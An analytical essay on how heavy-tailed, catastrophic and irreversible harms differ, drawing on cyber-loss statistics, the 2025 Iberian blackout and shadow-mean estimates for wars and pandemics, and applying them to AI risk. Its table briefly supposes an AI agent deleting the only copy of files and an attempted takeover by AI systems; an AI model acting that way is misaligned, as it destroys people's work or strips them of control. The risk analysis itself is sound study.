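# Heavy-tailed, catastrophic and unrecoverable harms from advanced AI

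## Three properties of harm, and what trial and error requires

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause harms ranging from a mistaken refund to, on the most pessimistic accounts, human extinction. Heavy-tailed, catastrophic and unrecoverable are separate properties of harm, although people who write about the upper end of that range often use the words together, as if any one implied the others. A set of losses can have a heavy tail even though nearly every victim recovers. An enormous event can leave a country much as it was a week later, and something can be lost permanently without mattering much. The distinction matters because only some kinds of harm rule out learning by trial and error. Societies made boilers, aircraft and medicines tolerably safe largely this way, by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

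### Three cases

Data breaches are the standard example of a risk in which a few events cause most of the harm. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) gathered reports of personal records that organisations had lost through theft or accident. Since 2007, breaches of more than 50,000 records made up fewer than one in ten events but about 99 percent of all the records lost. Financial losses are similarly concentrated. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the median loss from security incidents of every kind between 2015 and 2024 is $603,000, while a few huge losses raise the mean to $14 million. Most victims stay in business, as the median loss is well under 1 percent of the victim's annual revenue. The worst 5 percent of losses exceed a year's revenue, which may well put a company out of business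 but does not destroy an economy.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The largest loss that one event can cause is its cap, written H. A grid cannot drop more load than it is carrying, so the cap on lost power was known, and the blackout reached it. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost load at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, 100 percent in both countries. The length of the outage had no such cap. Portugal had its grid back after 12 hours and Spain after 16.

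Later that year, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed the G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files. According to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, the government judged in October 2025 that it could not expect to recover the data because nobody had made a backup. The loss is small relative to a national economy, but it appears to be permanent.

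### What each property belongs to

A heavy tail is a property of a loss distribution, which gives the probabilities of losses of each size across many events of one kind, so a single breach cannot have one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that a loss exceeds x, multiplied by e^(λx), grows without limit as x grows, for every positive λ. This means that the probability of a loss exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential.

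The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance of a loss above x falls as x^(−α). The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, fitted such a law to more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organisations, and measured each event by its number of victims. Their fit gives a tail exponent of 0.74. An event ten times as large is then about 5.5 times as rare, and one a hundred times as large about 30 times as rare. An exponential tail that agreed about the first tenfold step would make the second step rarer by a factor of 25 million. (The data are too few to rule out rival curves that thin faster at the far end.)

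Strictly, a capped loss cannot be heavy-tailed, because the chance of exceeding the cap is zero. Applied work still uses the term for losses that keep the heavy-tailed shape up to the cap. Wheatley and colleagues found this pattern in data breaches, which had a very heavy tail with a cap of about 200 million records in 2015.

Size is a property of a single event, and a catastrophe is an event that causes a very large loss, whether or not recovery follows. Authors differ on how large the loss must be.

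Recoverability is a property of the state that follows an event, not of the event or the distribution. The Daejeon fire shows this clearly. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the fire took down 96 government systems, 95 of which had backups. The G-Drive was the exception because no copy of it existed elsewhere. The blackout was similar, because most power stations need outside power to start. In Portugal, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's grid operators, two plants that can start unaided managed to do so only in the late afternoon, after failed attempts, and a line from Spain then sped up the recovery. Without those plants and that line, the same loss of 5,900 megawatts of load would have led to a much longer blackout.

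"No way back" can mean irreversible or unrecoverable. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo the particular loss, whatever its size, as with a burnt file or a death. A harm is unrecoverable if the society can no longer regain its earlier capacities and prospects. Unrecoverable harms are a very small subset of irreversible ones, since societies lose irreplaceable things every day and go on.

One event can also cause both reversible and irreversible harm. Spain and Portugal had electricity again within a day, but perhaps eight people died in circumstances linked to the outage, including generator fumes and candle fires. A company that leaks customer records can pay its costs and return to profit, but the leaked identity numbers can't be made secret again, and Wheatley and colleagues stress that they add to a growing stock held by criminals.

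### The eight combinations

Each property can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. The examples use two terms from AI. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as placing orders or editing files, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Heavy tail across events | Catastrophe | Irreversible | Example | Does the society recover? |
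|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A shop's chatbot quotes wrong delivery fees, a few dollars each time, and the shop refunds them | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | A purchasing agent places mistaken orders: most are trivial, a few come close to the $10,000 limit that its owner set, and sellers take everything back | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | A country's only payment network fails completely, for about the same few hours each time (strained) | Yes |
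| Yes | Yes | No | The Iberian blackout, a giant among many mostly small outages (strained) | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | An agent with access to one small folder deletes the only copy of the files in it | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | An ordinary theft of personal records; the public release of a weak model's weights | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | An attempted takeover by AI systems that either fails cheaply or succeeds completely | Not if it succeeds |
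| Yes | Yes | Yes | A great war | So far, yes; after a greater one, perhaps not |

The purchasing agent's spending limit caps the loss from each order at $10,000, but it does not cap the number of orders. The limit holds however strange the agent's reasoning is, and nobody has to predict which mistakes the agent will make.

The blackout is in a heavy-tailed row, even though it had a known maximum, because the distribution includes outages of all sizes. Henderson and colleagues list power outages among the things for which researchers have found power laws.

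Both rows with a reversible catastrophe are imperfect examples. Very large events tend to kill people, which is irreversible, so these entries are correct only if we classify each event by its main loss. A clearer example would be an almost purely financial loss. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from their fit to a cyber event that costs $200 billion, which they expect about once in two centuries and call "by no means crippling" to the global insurance market. They write from the insurers' perspective, and the standard deviation of their estimate is three times the estimate, so the figure of two centuries is unreliable. Their claim that the market would survive is easier to believe, because by their account it has survived two natural disasters of that size in the past twenty years.

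The loss in the takeover row can take only two values, nearly nothing or everything, so it has no heavy tail. It is still the worst entry in the table, and anyone who measures a harm's danger by how heavy its tail is would overlook it.

No row in the table has a small loss from which the society does not recover. Suppose a government hands some of its powers to AI systems under an arrangement that nobody can later revoke, and the systems govern well for years. Nobody loses anything on the day of the handover, so the event is small and unrecoverable if we count only that day. If we also count the prospects that the society gave up, the event was a catastrophe from the start. People who disagree about whether a loss can be both small and unrecoverable are therefore probably disagreeing about what "loss" includes.

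### Trial and error as a loop

Societal trial and error is a loop. People deploy a technology, observe its harms, find the causes, correct them and continue. For the loop to turn, five things have to hold:

1. People notice the harm.
2. They find its cause.
3. A correction exists.
4. The society survives with the means to apply the correction.
5. There is time to apply it before the next failure.

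Trial and error requires people to notice errors, but a company has every reason to keep quiet about a theft of its customers' records, so lawmakers had to force disclosure. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, report that European rules give an organisation 72 hours to disclose a breach that harms users' privacy, and that all 50 American states now require disclosure. Even when people notice a breach, they may not know its scale. Almost 40 percent of the breaches in the 2015 data set had no known size. The 2019 paper also recommends studying near misses, as is done in nuclear safety. An analyst who counts only costs will overlook them, but people can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from an accident, with little or no harm.

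A panel of 49 people took a little over ten months to determine what caused the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and disconnecting generators, which interacted until the system failed. Digital Substation notes that the grid had too few of the right instruments for the panel to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse, so some details are permanently lost. The panel still found enough to act on, which is all that trial and error requires of an investigation.

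Corrections were also available. ENTSO-E describes the recommended fixes as "already technologically deployable", and at least one is simple. Spanish rules from 1998 let the 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, which left almost no margin before protective devices began to disconnect generators. The panel recommends lowering the limit to 420 kilovolts.

Trial and error can work even when a harm is irreversible, because a correction only has to fix the practice that caused the harm. Adding a backup system now won't recover the G-Drive's files, but it will protect the next data store. Much of what engineers know about safety comes from accidents that killed people.

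Releasing a model's weights publicly removes the most direct way to correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it when someone discovers a dangerous use. Once the weights are public, other people hold copies that the company cannot withdraw, and it cannot patch a copy whose owner does not want the patch. This is true even if the model has done no harm so far and society is functioning well. Other corrections remain, such as better defences against the misuse and more caution before the next release, and whether they are enough will depend on what the model can do. The G-Drive case was different because the fire was over, whereas a released model can go on causing harm. A source of harm that cannot be removed hinders trial and error more than past harm that cannot be undone, which hinders it only a little.

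To learn from a failure, survivors need instruments, skilled people and the authority to change things, so it isn't enough that some people are still alive. The Iberian blackout barely disturbed the rest of Europe, so ENTSO-E could appoint two experts from unaffected grid operators to lead the inquiry. It could not have done so if every grid had failed at once.

Trial and error also requires enough time between failures to learn from them. The cascade that brought down the Iberian grid lasted about 90 seconds, so the learning had to happen between blackouts. Europe had gone more than twenty years without one so severe, and a gap that long leaves ample time for a ten-month inquiry. Software leaves less spare time because users can be slow to install fixes. The 2019 paper on data breaches cites a study of web browsers in which the delays before users installed updates followed a power law,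 so many machines could go without an available fix for a very long time. AI could leave even less time, because if thousands of copies of one model share a flaw, the next failure may happen before anyone has read the log of the last one.

### Severity and recovery on one scale

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, ranks AI risks on a single scale of severity. Individual and local harms are at the bottom. Above them are catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but "allow for eventual recovery", and at the top are existential risks, from which humanity could never regain its full potential. The lower levels depend on how many people are affected, while the top level depends on whether recovery is possible. For example, the survey classes AI surveillance that gives a government control over hundreds of millions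 of people as catastrophic, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, although both could affect the same number of people. The scale has no separate level for small irreversible losses, so the loss of the G-Drive would be grouped with traffic jams and local power cuts.

Grey and Segerie also write that learning from failure "becomes impossible by definition". This applies only to existential risks, since catastrophic risks, as they define them, leave a society that recovers and can learn. But soon afterwards they head a paragraph with the claim that higher-severity risks are irreversible mistakes with permanent consequences, and they describe catastrophic and existential risks together as "a fundamentally different challenge". The argument that follows concerns only existential catastrophe. A reader who took the heading literally would count the 1918 influenza,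 one of their examples of a catastrophe, as a mistake from which nobody can learn.

"Impossible" is a little too strong even for the existential grade. People living under a regime they can never remove might have noticed the harm, found its cause and worked out what should have been done, but they would lack the means to do it. In that case the loop breaks at its fourth condition with the first two intact, whereas extinction breaks all of them.

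Authors also define the terms differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, so extinction counts as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie's scale defines a catastrophe as allowing recovery, so extinction does not count. The claim that catastrophic AI risks give no second chance is therefore false by definition on Grey and Segerie's scale, but true of some cases under Chin's definition. Chin cites two schemes that list reversibility separately from the severity of a harm, one of them the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. However, Chin's own framework does not include reversibility among its seven dimensions, which are intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order.

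## Heavy-tailed losses

A heavy tail is the only one of the three properties that people can sometimes estimate from a list of past losses. For a power law, that mostly means estimating the tail exponent α. If u is the smallest loss, the chance of a loss above x is (x/u)^(−α).

### The arithmetic of a power law

The table compares three power laws with an exponential law, all with a smallest loss of $1,000. The exponential law has an average loss of $2,000, the same as the power law with an α of 2. The last column gives the largest loss's typical share of the total of 10,000 losses.

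| Law | Above $10,000 | Above $100,000 | Above $1 million | Share of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 10^43 | 1 in 10^434 | 0.05 percent |
| Power law, α = 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | just under 1 percent |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 percent |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 | about 50 percent |

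Even if we raise the exponential law's average until one loss in ten exceeds $10,000, as under the power law with an α of 1, the chance of a loss above $100,000 is still only 1 in 100 billion. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size makes a loss rarer by the same factor, 10^α.

The exponent also determines whether the losses have a finite mean. With an α of 2, losses between $1,000 and $10,000 contribute $1,800 to the mean, those between $10,000 and $100,000 contribute $180, the next tenfold band contributes $18, and the sum over all bands is $2,000. With an α of 1, every tenfold band contributes the same $2,300, and because there is no last band, the sum grows without limit. The mean is therefore infinite whenever α is 1 or below. Each loss is still finite, but the average has no finite value to approach as more losses are recorded. The variance, which measures spread and depends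 on squared losses, is infinite whenever α is 2 or below.

As losses accumulate, the largest loss's share of the total shrinks towards zero if α is above 1, but stays about the same if α is below 1. For α below 1, Wheatley and colleagues use the rule that the largest loss should be about (1 − α)/α times the sum of all the others, which makes its share of the total roughly 1 − α. That share is 30 percent at an α of 0.7 and 65 percent at 0.35.

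Terms for these tails vary between fields. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of environmental economics, calls a tail "fat" if it follows a power law at the far end, and "heavy" if it thins faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential. Under these definitions, a power law is not heavy-tailed. Other writers treat the two words as synonyms. "Long tail" is even more confusing, because insurers use it for claims that arrive years after the event, and marketers use it for the many products that sell only a few copies each.

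The term "tail index" often means the exponent α, but *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses it for 1/α. The paper's tail index of 0.81 for complaints about cybercrime therefore means an α of 1.24, and a reader who took 0.81 for α would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

### Why past averages mislead

If α is 1 or below, the average of past losses tends to rise as more losses are recorded. At an α of 0.7, a record with ten times as many losses typically has an average about 2.7 times as high, even though the risk has not changed. An analyst could easily mistake this rise for a worsening threat.

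An α slightly above 1 gives a finite mean, but most losses fall far below it. With an α of 1.1 and a smallest loss of $1,000, the mean is $11,000, and 93 percent of losses are smaller than that. A short list of losses will probably contain none of the huge ones that pull the mean up, so its average will usually be below the true mean. Real losses show a similar gap between the typical loss and the average. Wheatley and colleagues cite a database of 1,579 losses related to data breaches, each above $100,000, in which the median is $1.5 million and the mean is $43 million.

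Past records are also a poor guide to the size of future losses. Under a power law, the average amount by which a new record exceeds the old one grows with the old record, whereas under an exponential law it stays the same. For a power law with an α of 2, a loss that breaks a $1 billion record averages $2 billion.

Hurricanes appear to have a thin tail when measured by intensity and a heavy tail when measured by damage. Conte and Kelly note that when Patricia became the most intense hurricane on record in 2015, its central pressure was only 1.1 percent below the previous record. By contrast, Katrina, the most damaging hurricane since 1980, cost 10 percent more than the next, which cost 44 percent more than the third. Conte and Kelly also describe a normal distribution, or bell curve, fitted to US hurricane damage. Under that distribution, only 1 percent of storms would exceed $31.1 billion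 in damage, but three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did.

### Where heavy tails come from

Multiplicative growth can produce a heavy tail without anything extreme happening on any one day. Suppose a harm doubles every day until someone stops it, and each day there is an even chance that someone does. The chance that it grows to at least 2^n times its original size is 1 in 2^n, which is a power law with an α of 1. α rises to 2 if the daily chance of stopping the harm is three in four, and falls to about 0.4 if it is one in four. Faster detection therefore makes the tail lighter as well as reducing the average harm.

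Contagion works in much the same way. Each machine infected by a computer worm can infect several others, so the number of infections multiplies until defenders stop the worm or there are no machines left to infect.

Cascades can also have heavy tails. If each failure causes well under one further failure on average, chains soon die out and very long ones are exponentially rare. As that average approaches one, cascade sizes approach a power law with an α of 0.5. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that heavy tails often come from cascades of this general kind, and mention the 2008 financial crisis, when overnight lending between banks froze.

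When firms depend on the same supplier or system, one failure can cause losses at all of them. In a survey that Wheatley and colleagues cite, 44 percent of 600 firms had suffered a significant data breach because of a vendor. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models the same problem for AI agents. Agents at several firms cause incidents independently, but a fraction s of the incidents disrupts a software service that all the firms rely on. If n incidents are expected, the chance that at least one disrupts the shared service is 1 − e^(−sn). With 100 expected incidents and an s of 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent.

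The model does not produce a heavy tail, because it gives every common loss the same size, however often such losses occur. Shared dependencies could produce one only if the services differed enormously in their number of customers, so that most failures hit a few firms and a rare one hit nearly all of them. The market for AI models is at least very concentrated. Three providers are behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so a defect in one company's model could reach a large share of users at once.

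### What cyber losses show

Data breaches and other cyber losses are the best-measured harms that resemble those from AI. In a 2015 study, Wheatley and colleagues fitted a power law with a cap to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each that became public worldwide between January 2007 and April 2015. The exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over that period, so the tail became heavier. A power law without a cap fits these breaches far worse.

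The 2019 paper by Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette covers American organisations only. For breaches by outside hackers since 2014, of which 167 exceeded 25,000 records, they estimate an α of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.03. In their full data, which include other causes and go back to 2005, the largest breach accounts for 3 billion of about 14 billion records, or 21 percent. (The paper says 30 percent, which does not match its own totals.)

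Here too, the very largest breaches are rarer than a pure power law predicts. A capped power law and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fit the data about equally well. The lognormal is heavy-tailed and has no cap, but its mean and variance are finite. The shortage of very large breaches is therefore well established, but it is unclear what explains it.

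Researchers also disagree about whether breaches are getting worse. Wheatley and colleagues mention a rival 2016 analysis by Edwards and colleagues that found no growth in the tail. Later results from Wheatley's team may partly explain the disagreement, because only hacks became larger over time, while accidental disclosures, insider thefts and lost devices stayed roughly the same size.

Estimates of the tail exponent vary more for losses measured in money. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed processes, in eight lines of business. Six of those eight exponents are below 1, but only two are significantly below it. Losses in the cybercrime complaints have a milder tail, with an α of 1.24, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. Fraud makes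 up 87 percent of the complaints, so this estimate is weak evidence about losses from worms or failures of shared services.

Some of this variation may come from whether losses are counted in records or dollars. Large breaches cost less per record than small ones. If cost grows as the number of records to the power b, a tail exponent of α in records becomes α/b in dollars. Wheatley and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.3 for b from data that include large breaches, which would turn an α of 0.35 into a dollar exponent of 1.17. A risk with an infinite mean in records would then have a finite mean in dollars. They also cite an estimate of 0.76 from smaller breaches, which would give a dollar exponent of only 0.46.

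Whether a particular estimate falls just above or just below 1 deserves little weight. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) defends the use of such models but concedes that one can never be certain a real data set comes from an infinite-mean model, even when that model fits best.

### What is known about AI losses

Nobody appears to have published a reliable tail exponent for losses from AI. The main obstacle is that AI incident databases mostly contain severity ratings, not measured losses. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, one of the larger collections, that covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, for ten kinds of harm that it might cause directly, indirectly or by inference. Such ratings can rank incidents, but they do not show whether one was ten or a thousand times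 as harmful as another, and a tail exponent depends on those ratios.

Incident records also contain very few severe cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines records of self-driving and navigation incidents, of which 96 percent are negligible or minor and only three count as "substantial". The standard error of a fitted exponent α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses in the tail, so with three losses it is more than half of α.

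The closest thing to a measurement of the tail of AI losses is a study of how severe language models' errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 language models 10,000 questions each and had other models score the severity of every mistake from 0 to 4, while people checked a sample. A pure power law is not the best fit for any of the models. For 17 of them, the best-fitting curve falls more slowly than an exponential, but Wang acknowledges that a scale ending at 4 can't be used to determine how the tail behaves for much more severe errors.

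Wang's slopes also can't be converted into an exponent for losses without knowing how much the loss grows with each point on the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, has a slope of about 0.66 per point. If each point meant ten times the loss, α would be 0.66 and the mean infinite, but if each point doubled the loss, α would be about 2.2 and both the mean and variance would be finite. Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones, and the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

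Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier. They note that the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because AI use grew very quickly over the same years. The largest of many losses tends to exceed the largest of a few under any distribution without a cap, even an exponential one.

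Because there is so little data, some researchers have turned to models. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) asks when a sudden change in an AI system would produce a heavy-tailed loss. His model has a randomly fluctuating control parameter, which could represent computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. The system is stable and the loss is zero until the parameter crosses a threshold, at which point the system jumps to a distant state and the loss depends on how far it jumps.

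A threshold makes the tail heavy if the loss grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. Suppose the parameter ends up a distance d past the threshold and the loss is 1/d. A loss above 1,000 then requires d to be less than 1/1,000, and the chance of landing in so narrow a strip is proportional to its width. This gives a power law with an α of 1, even if the parameter itself stays within a limited range. If the loss is instead proportional to d, it is heavy-tailed only if the parameter is.

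Perrier's theorem assumes a loss that grows without limit near the threshold. But in his worked example, the size of the jump is proportional to the square root of d, so it is smallest at the threshold. The example therefore needs a heavy-tailed parameter, and nobody has shown that any real AI system has one. Perrier notes the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk".

In a related paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar technology. For an AI-driven warehouse robot, an analyst would start from data on ordinary robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure with a power-law tail. Experts would choose that probability and the exponent, then revise both as incidents occurred. This may be a sensible way to plan, but the heavy tail is an assumption of the model, so the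 model can't be evidence that losses are heavy-tailed.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned with events that are missing from the data. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They warn of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For example, they have had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

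In this model, the expected yearly loss from a type of event is its frequency times its average cost. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. It adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who looks mainly at the past, and has only a 20 percent chance of counting this disaster, would leave out $400 million of that on average.

This calculation requires an average cost, which the model assumes is finite. Its formulas for the precision of the estimates also require a finite variance. If AI losses had an exponent of 0.6 or 0.7, as cyber losses seem to, neither the average nor the variance would be finite without a cap on losses. Carpenter and colleagues list disruption of infrastructure, energy failures, biological weapons and military escalation as possible AI catastrophes, and write that the "moments, variances, and tail properties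 are unknown" for all of them.

Until better estimates are available, a tail exponent estimated from cyber losses is a reasonable first guess for AI harms that spread through shared software. However, the cyber estimates range from 0.35 to 1.24, so they don't settle whether the mean loss is finite. There is little reason to expect a similar exponent for other AI harms, and an all-or-nothing takeover attempt has no tail exponent.

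### What the exponent leaves open

The exponent α has no units, so thefts of records and mistaken orders for office supplies could both have an α of 0.7, even if the smallest theft counted is 50,000 records and the smallest order is one dollar.

The exponent also doesn't determine the largest possible loss, and a cap fitted to the same data can be badly wrong. Wheatley and colleagues expected their 2015 cap of about 200 million records to grow by half within five years. Their later data, which end in September 2017, already include the breach of 3 billion records, fifteen times the 2015 cap. The true limit was the size of the largest database that someone could steal, which isn't recorded in a list of past thefts.

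The calculation does not include recovery. The two 2024 papers on infinite-mean models use examples such as Belgian fire losses, with an α of about 1, and deaths in major earthquakes, for which the fitted mean is also infinite. Neither data set shows how large a loss would have to be before a society could not recover, because both include only losses after which someone remained to record them.

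## What a finite cap does to a heavy tail

If no event can cause a loss greater than H, the average loss is at most H, the average squared loss is at most H², and so on for every higher power, so the mean, the variance and all the other moments are finite. A capped distribution is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it can follow a power law so closely over every observed size that the cap can't be detected from the records. An analyst who fits an exponent below 1 to such records will wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. The value of the mean may depend mostly on the cap.

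### The mean of a capped power law

Take a power law whose smallest loss is 1, and discard every loss above H. The remaining losses make up a share 1 − H^(−α) of the original ones, so we divide all their probabilities by that share to make them add up to one again. Averaging over the range from 1 to H then gives, for any α other than 1,

mean = α/(1 − α) × (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − H^(−α)).

If α is exactly 1, the mean is ln H/(1 − 1/H), where ln is the natural logarithm. The general formula simplifies to 2H/(H + 1) when α is 2, and to the square root of H when α is 0.5.

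| Cap H, in multiples of the smallest loss | Mean, α = 2 | Mean, α = 1 | Mean, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 31.6 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 20.7 | 31,623 |

With a cap, the mean is finite in all three columns, but how much it depends on the cap varies with α. With an α of 2, an analyst can be wrong about the cap by a factor of a million and still get the mean right. With an α of 1, each thousandfold increase in the cap adds 6.9 to the mean, so a rough guess at the cap is good enough for most purposes. With an α of 0.5, the same increase multiplies the mean by almost 32, so the cap determines the mean.

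When a tail is very heavy, most of the mean comes from losses near the cap. With an α of 0.5, about 68 percent of it comes from losses within a factor of ten of the cap. If the cap is a billion, only one loss in 15,000 is that large, so a sample of 1,000 losses will probably contain none of them. Half of all such samples have an average below about 3,500, although the true mean is 31,623.

### The shadow mean

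Nassim Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo developed a way to estimate the mean of a loss that looks like a power law with an infinite mean but is known to have a cap. They describe it in general terms in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015). Estimating this mean is difficult because the standard tools for studying extreme losses treat capped and uncapped tails as different classes, and the tools for power laws assume that there is no cap.

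The first step is to stretch the data so that the cap disappears. If L is the smallest loss and y is an observed one, the method replaces y with

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

This barely changes losses far below the cap, but it sends losses close to the cap towards infinity. Suppose the losses are deaths and H is 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015. A death toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million on the new scale. A toll of 3.6 billion, half of humanity, becomes 5 billion, and a toll of 99 percent becomes 33 billion.

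The second step is to fit a curve to the stretched losses above some high threshold. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, under which a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than w with probability (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. This choice is justified by a theorem that, for a large class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller losses look like. If ξ is 1 or more, the stretched losses have an infinite mean.

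The third step converts each stretched loss z back to a real loss of H − (H − L) × e^((L−z)/H), which never exceeds H. Averaging these losses over the fitted curve gives a finite number, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

Two simpler ways to impose a cap are to discard every loss above H, as in the table, and to count every such loss as exactly H. For an α of 0.5 and a cap of a million, discarding gives a mean of 1,000, counting larger losses as H gives about 2,000, and the stretching method gives about 1,770. For the same α below 1 and a distant cap, discarding gives a lower mean than stretching, although Taleb and Cirillo write that it gives a higher one. They prefer stretching because it avoids an abrupt drop in probability to zero at H.

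### Wars and pandemics

The best-known application is to war. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They expressed each death toll as a share of the world's population at the time and converted it to the population of 2015. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths on this scale, their fit gives a ξ of 1.59, or an α of 0.63. If war deaths had no upper limit, that exponent would give an infinite mean and, as they point out, humanity's annihilation would be only a matter of time. But a war can't kill more people than are alive, so the mean is finite.

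With the world's population as the cap, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths for wars above the threshold, more than twice the plain average of 17.7 million for the recorded wars. The ratio varies with the threshold, from 2.9 for wars above 50,000 deaths to 1.85 for wars above a million. Raising the cap to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, because the mean grows as H to the power 1 − α, where H is the cap and the exponent is about 0.37 here.

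Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million. Twenty-five epidemics killed 200,000 or more, with an average of 13.9 million deaths. The fitted ξ is 1.62, almost the same as for wars. With a cap of 7.7 billion deaths, the world's population in 2020, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million for epidemics above the 200,000 threshold and 7 million for all epidemics.

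### How far to trust these estimates

Both papers argue convincingly that past averages can be far too low for this kind of harm, but the size of the shortfall is much less certain.

According to the fitted curve, nearly two-thirds of the shadow mean for wars comes from wars deadlier, relative to population, than any in the data. The deadliest in the data is China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed about 19 percent of the people then alive. The estimate therefore relies on the power law continuing past that point until the cap begins to matter, and it might not. Perhaps wars end before they kill a third of humanity because armies run out of soldiers and supplies. Or modern weapons may make the far tail heavier than the historical one, as Cirillo and Taleb fear. They note that a modern war could reach anyone, while a war among the Romans could not have reached Australia.

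That observation also implies that their cap is too high for ancient wars. If no ancient war could spread across the world, its true cap was the population within reach, which was well below the world's population. Rescaling makes this worse, because it turns the 38 million deaths of the Three Kingdoms period into about 1.35 billion. The pandemic paper's main analysis instead uses unadjusted deaths with a cap of 7.7 billion, although only about 392 million people were alive when the Black Death began. The paper reports that its conclusions also hold for rescaled deaths, which would raise the Black Death's toll to 2.7 billion.

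The shadow mean is also sensitive to small errors in ξ. For wars, the standard error of ξ is 0.13. If we keep the scale fixed and vary ξ by up to one standard error either way, the published formula gives a shadow mean between 22 million and 42 million deaths. Lowering ξ by two standard errors gives about 15 million, which is less than the plain average of the recorded wars.

For pandemics, the standard error is 0.52, so ξ is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value at which the mean of an uncapped power law becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show a finite mean even without a cap, though they think the variance would remain infinite. ξ stayed above 1 when they changed every death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and when they left out up to seven epidemics. These are good checks for inaccurate or missing records, but they can't make up for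 having only 25 large epidemics.

Some of the published figures also don't follow from the published formulas. For wars, the formula and parameters give a shadow mean of about 30.5 million, not 36.9 million, which reduces the ratio to the plain average from 2.1 to 1.7. The pandemic figure appears to be too low. The formula gives the published 20.1 million only with a scale of about 211,000, which describes all 72 epidemics together. With the scale estimated for the epidemics above 200,000 deaths, 1.17 million, it gives about 57 million, or four times the plain average. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction then gives a range from about 14 million to about 147 million. The correction therefore makes the pandemic shortfall larger, but its size can barely be estimated from the data.

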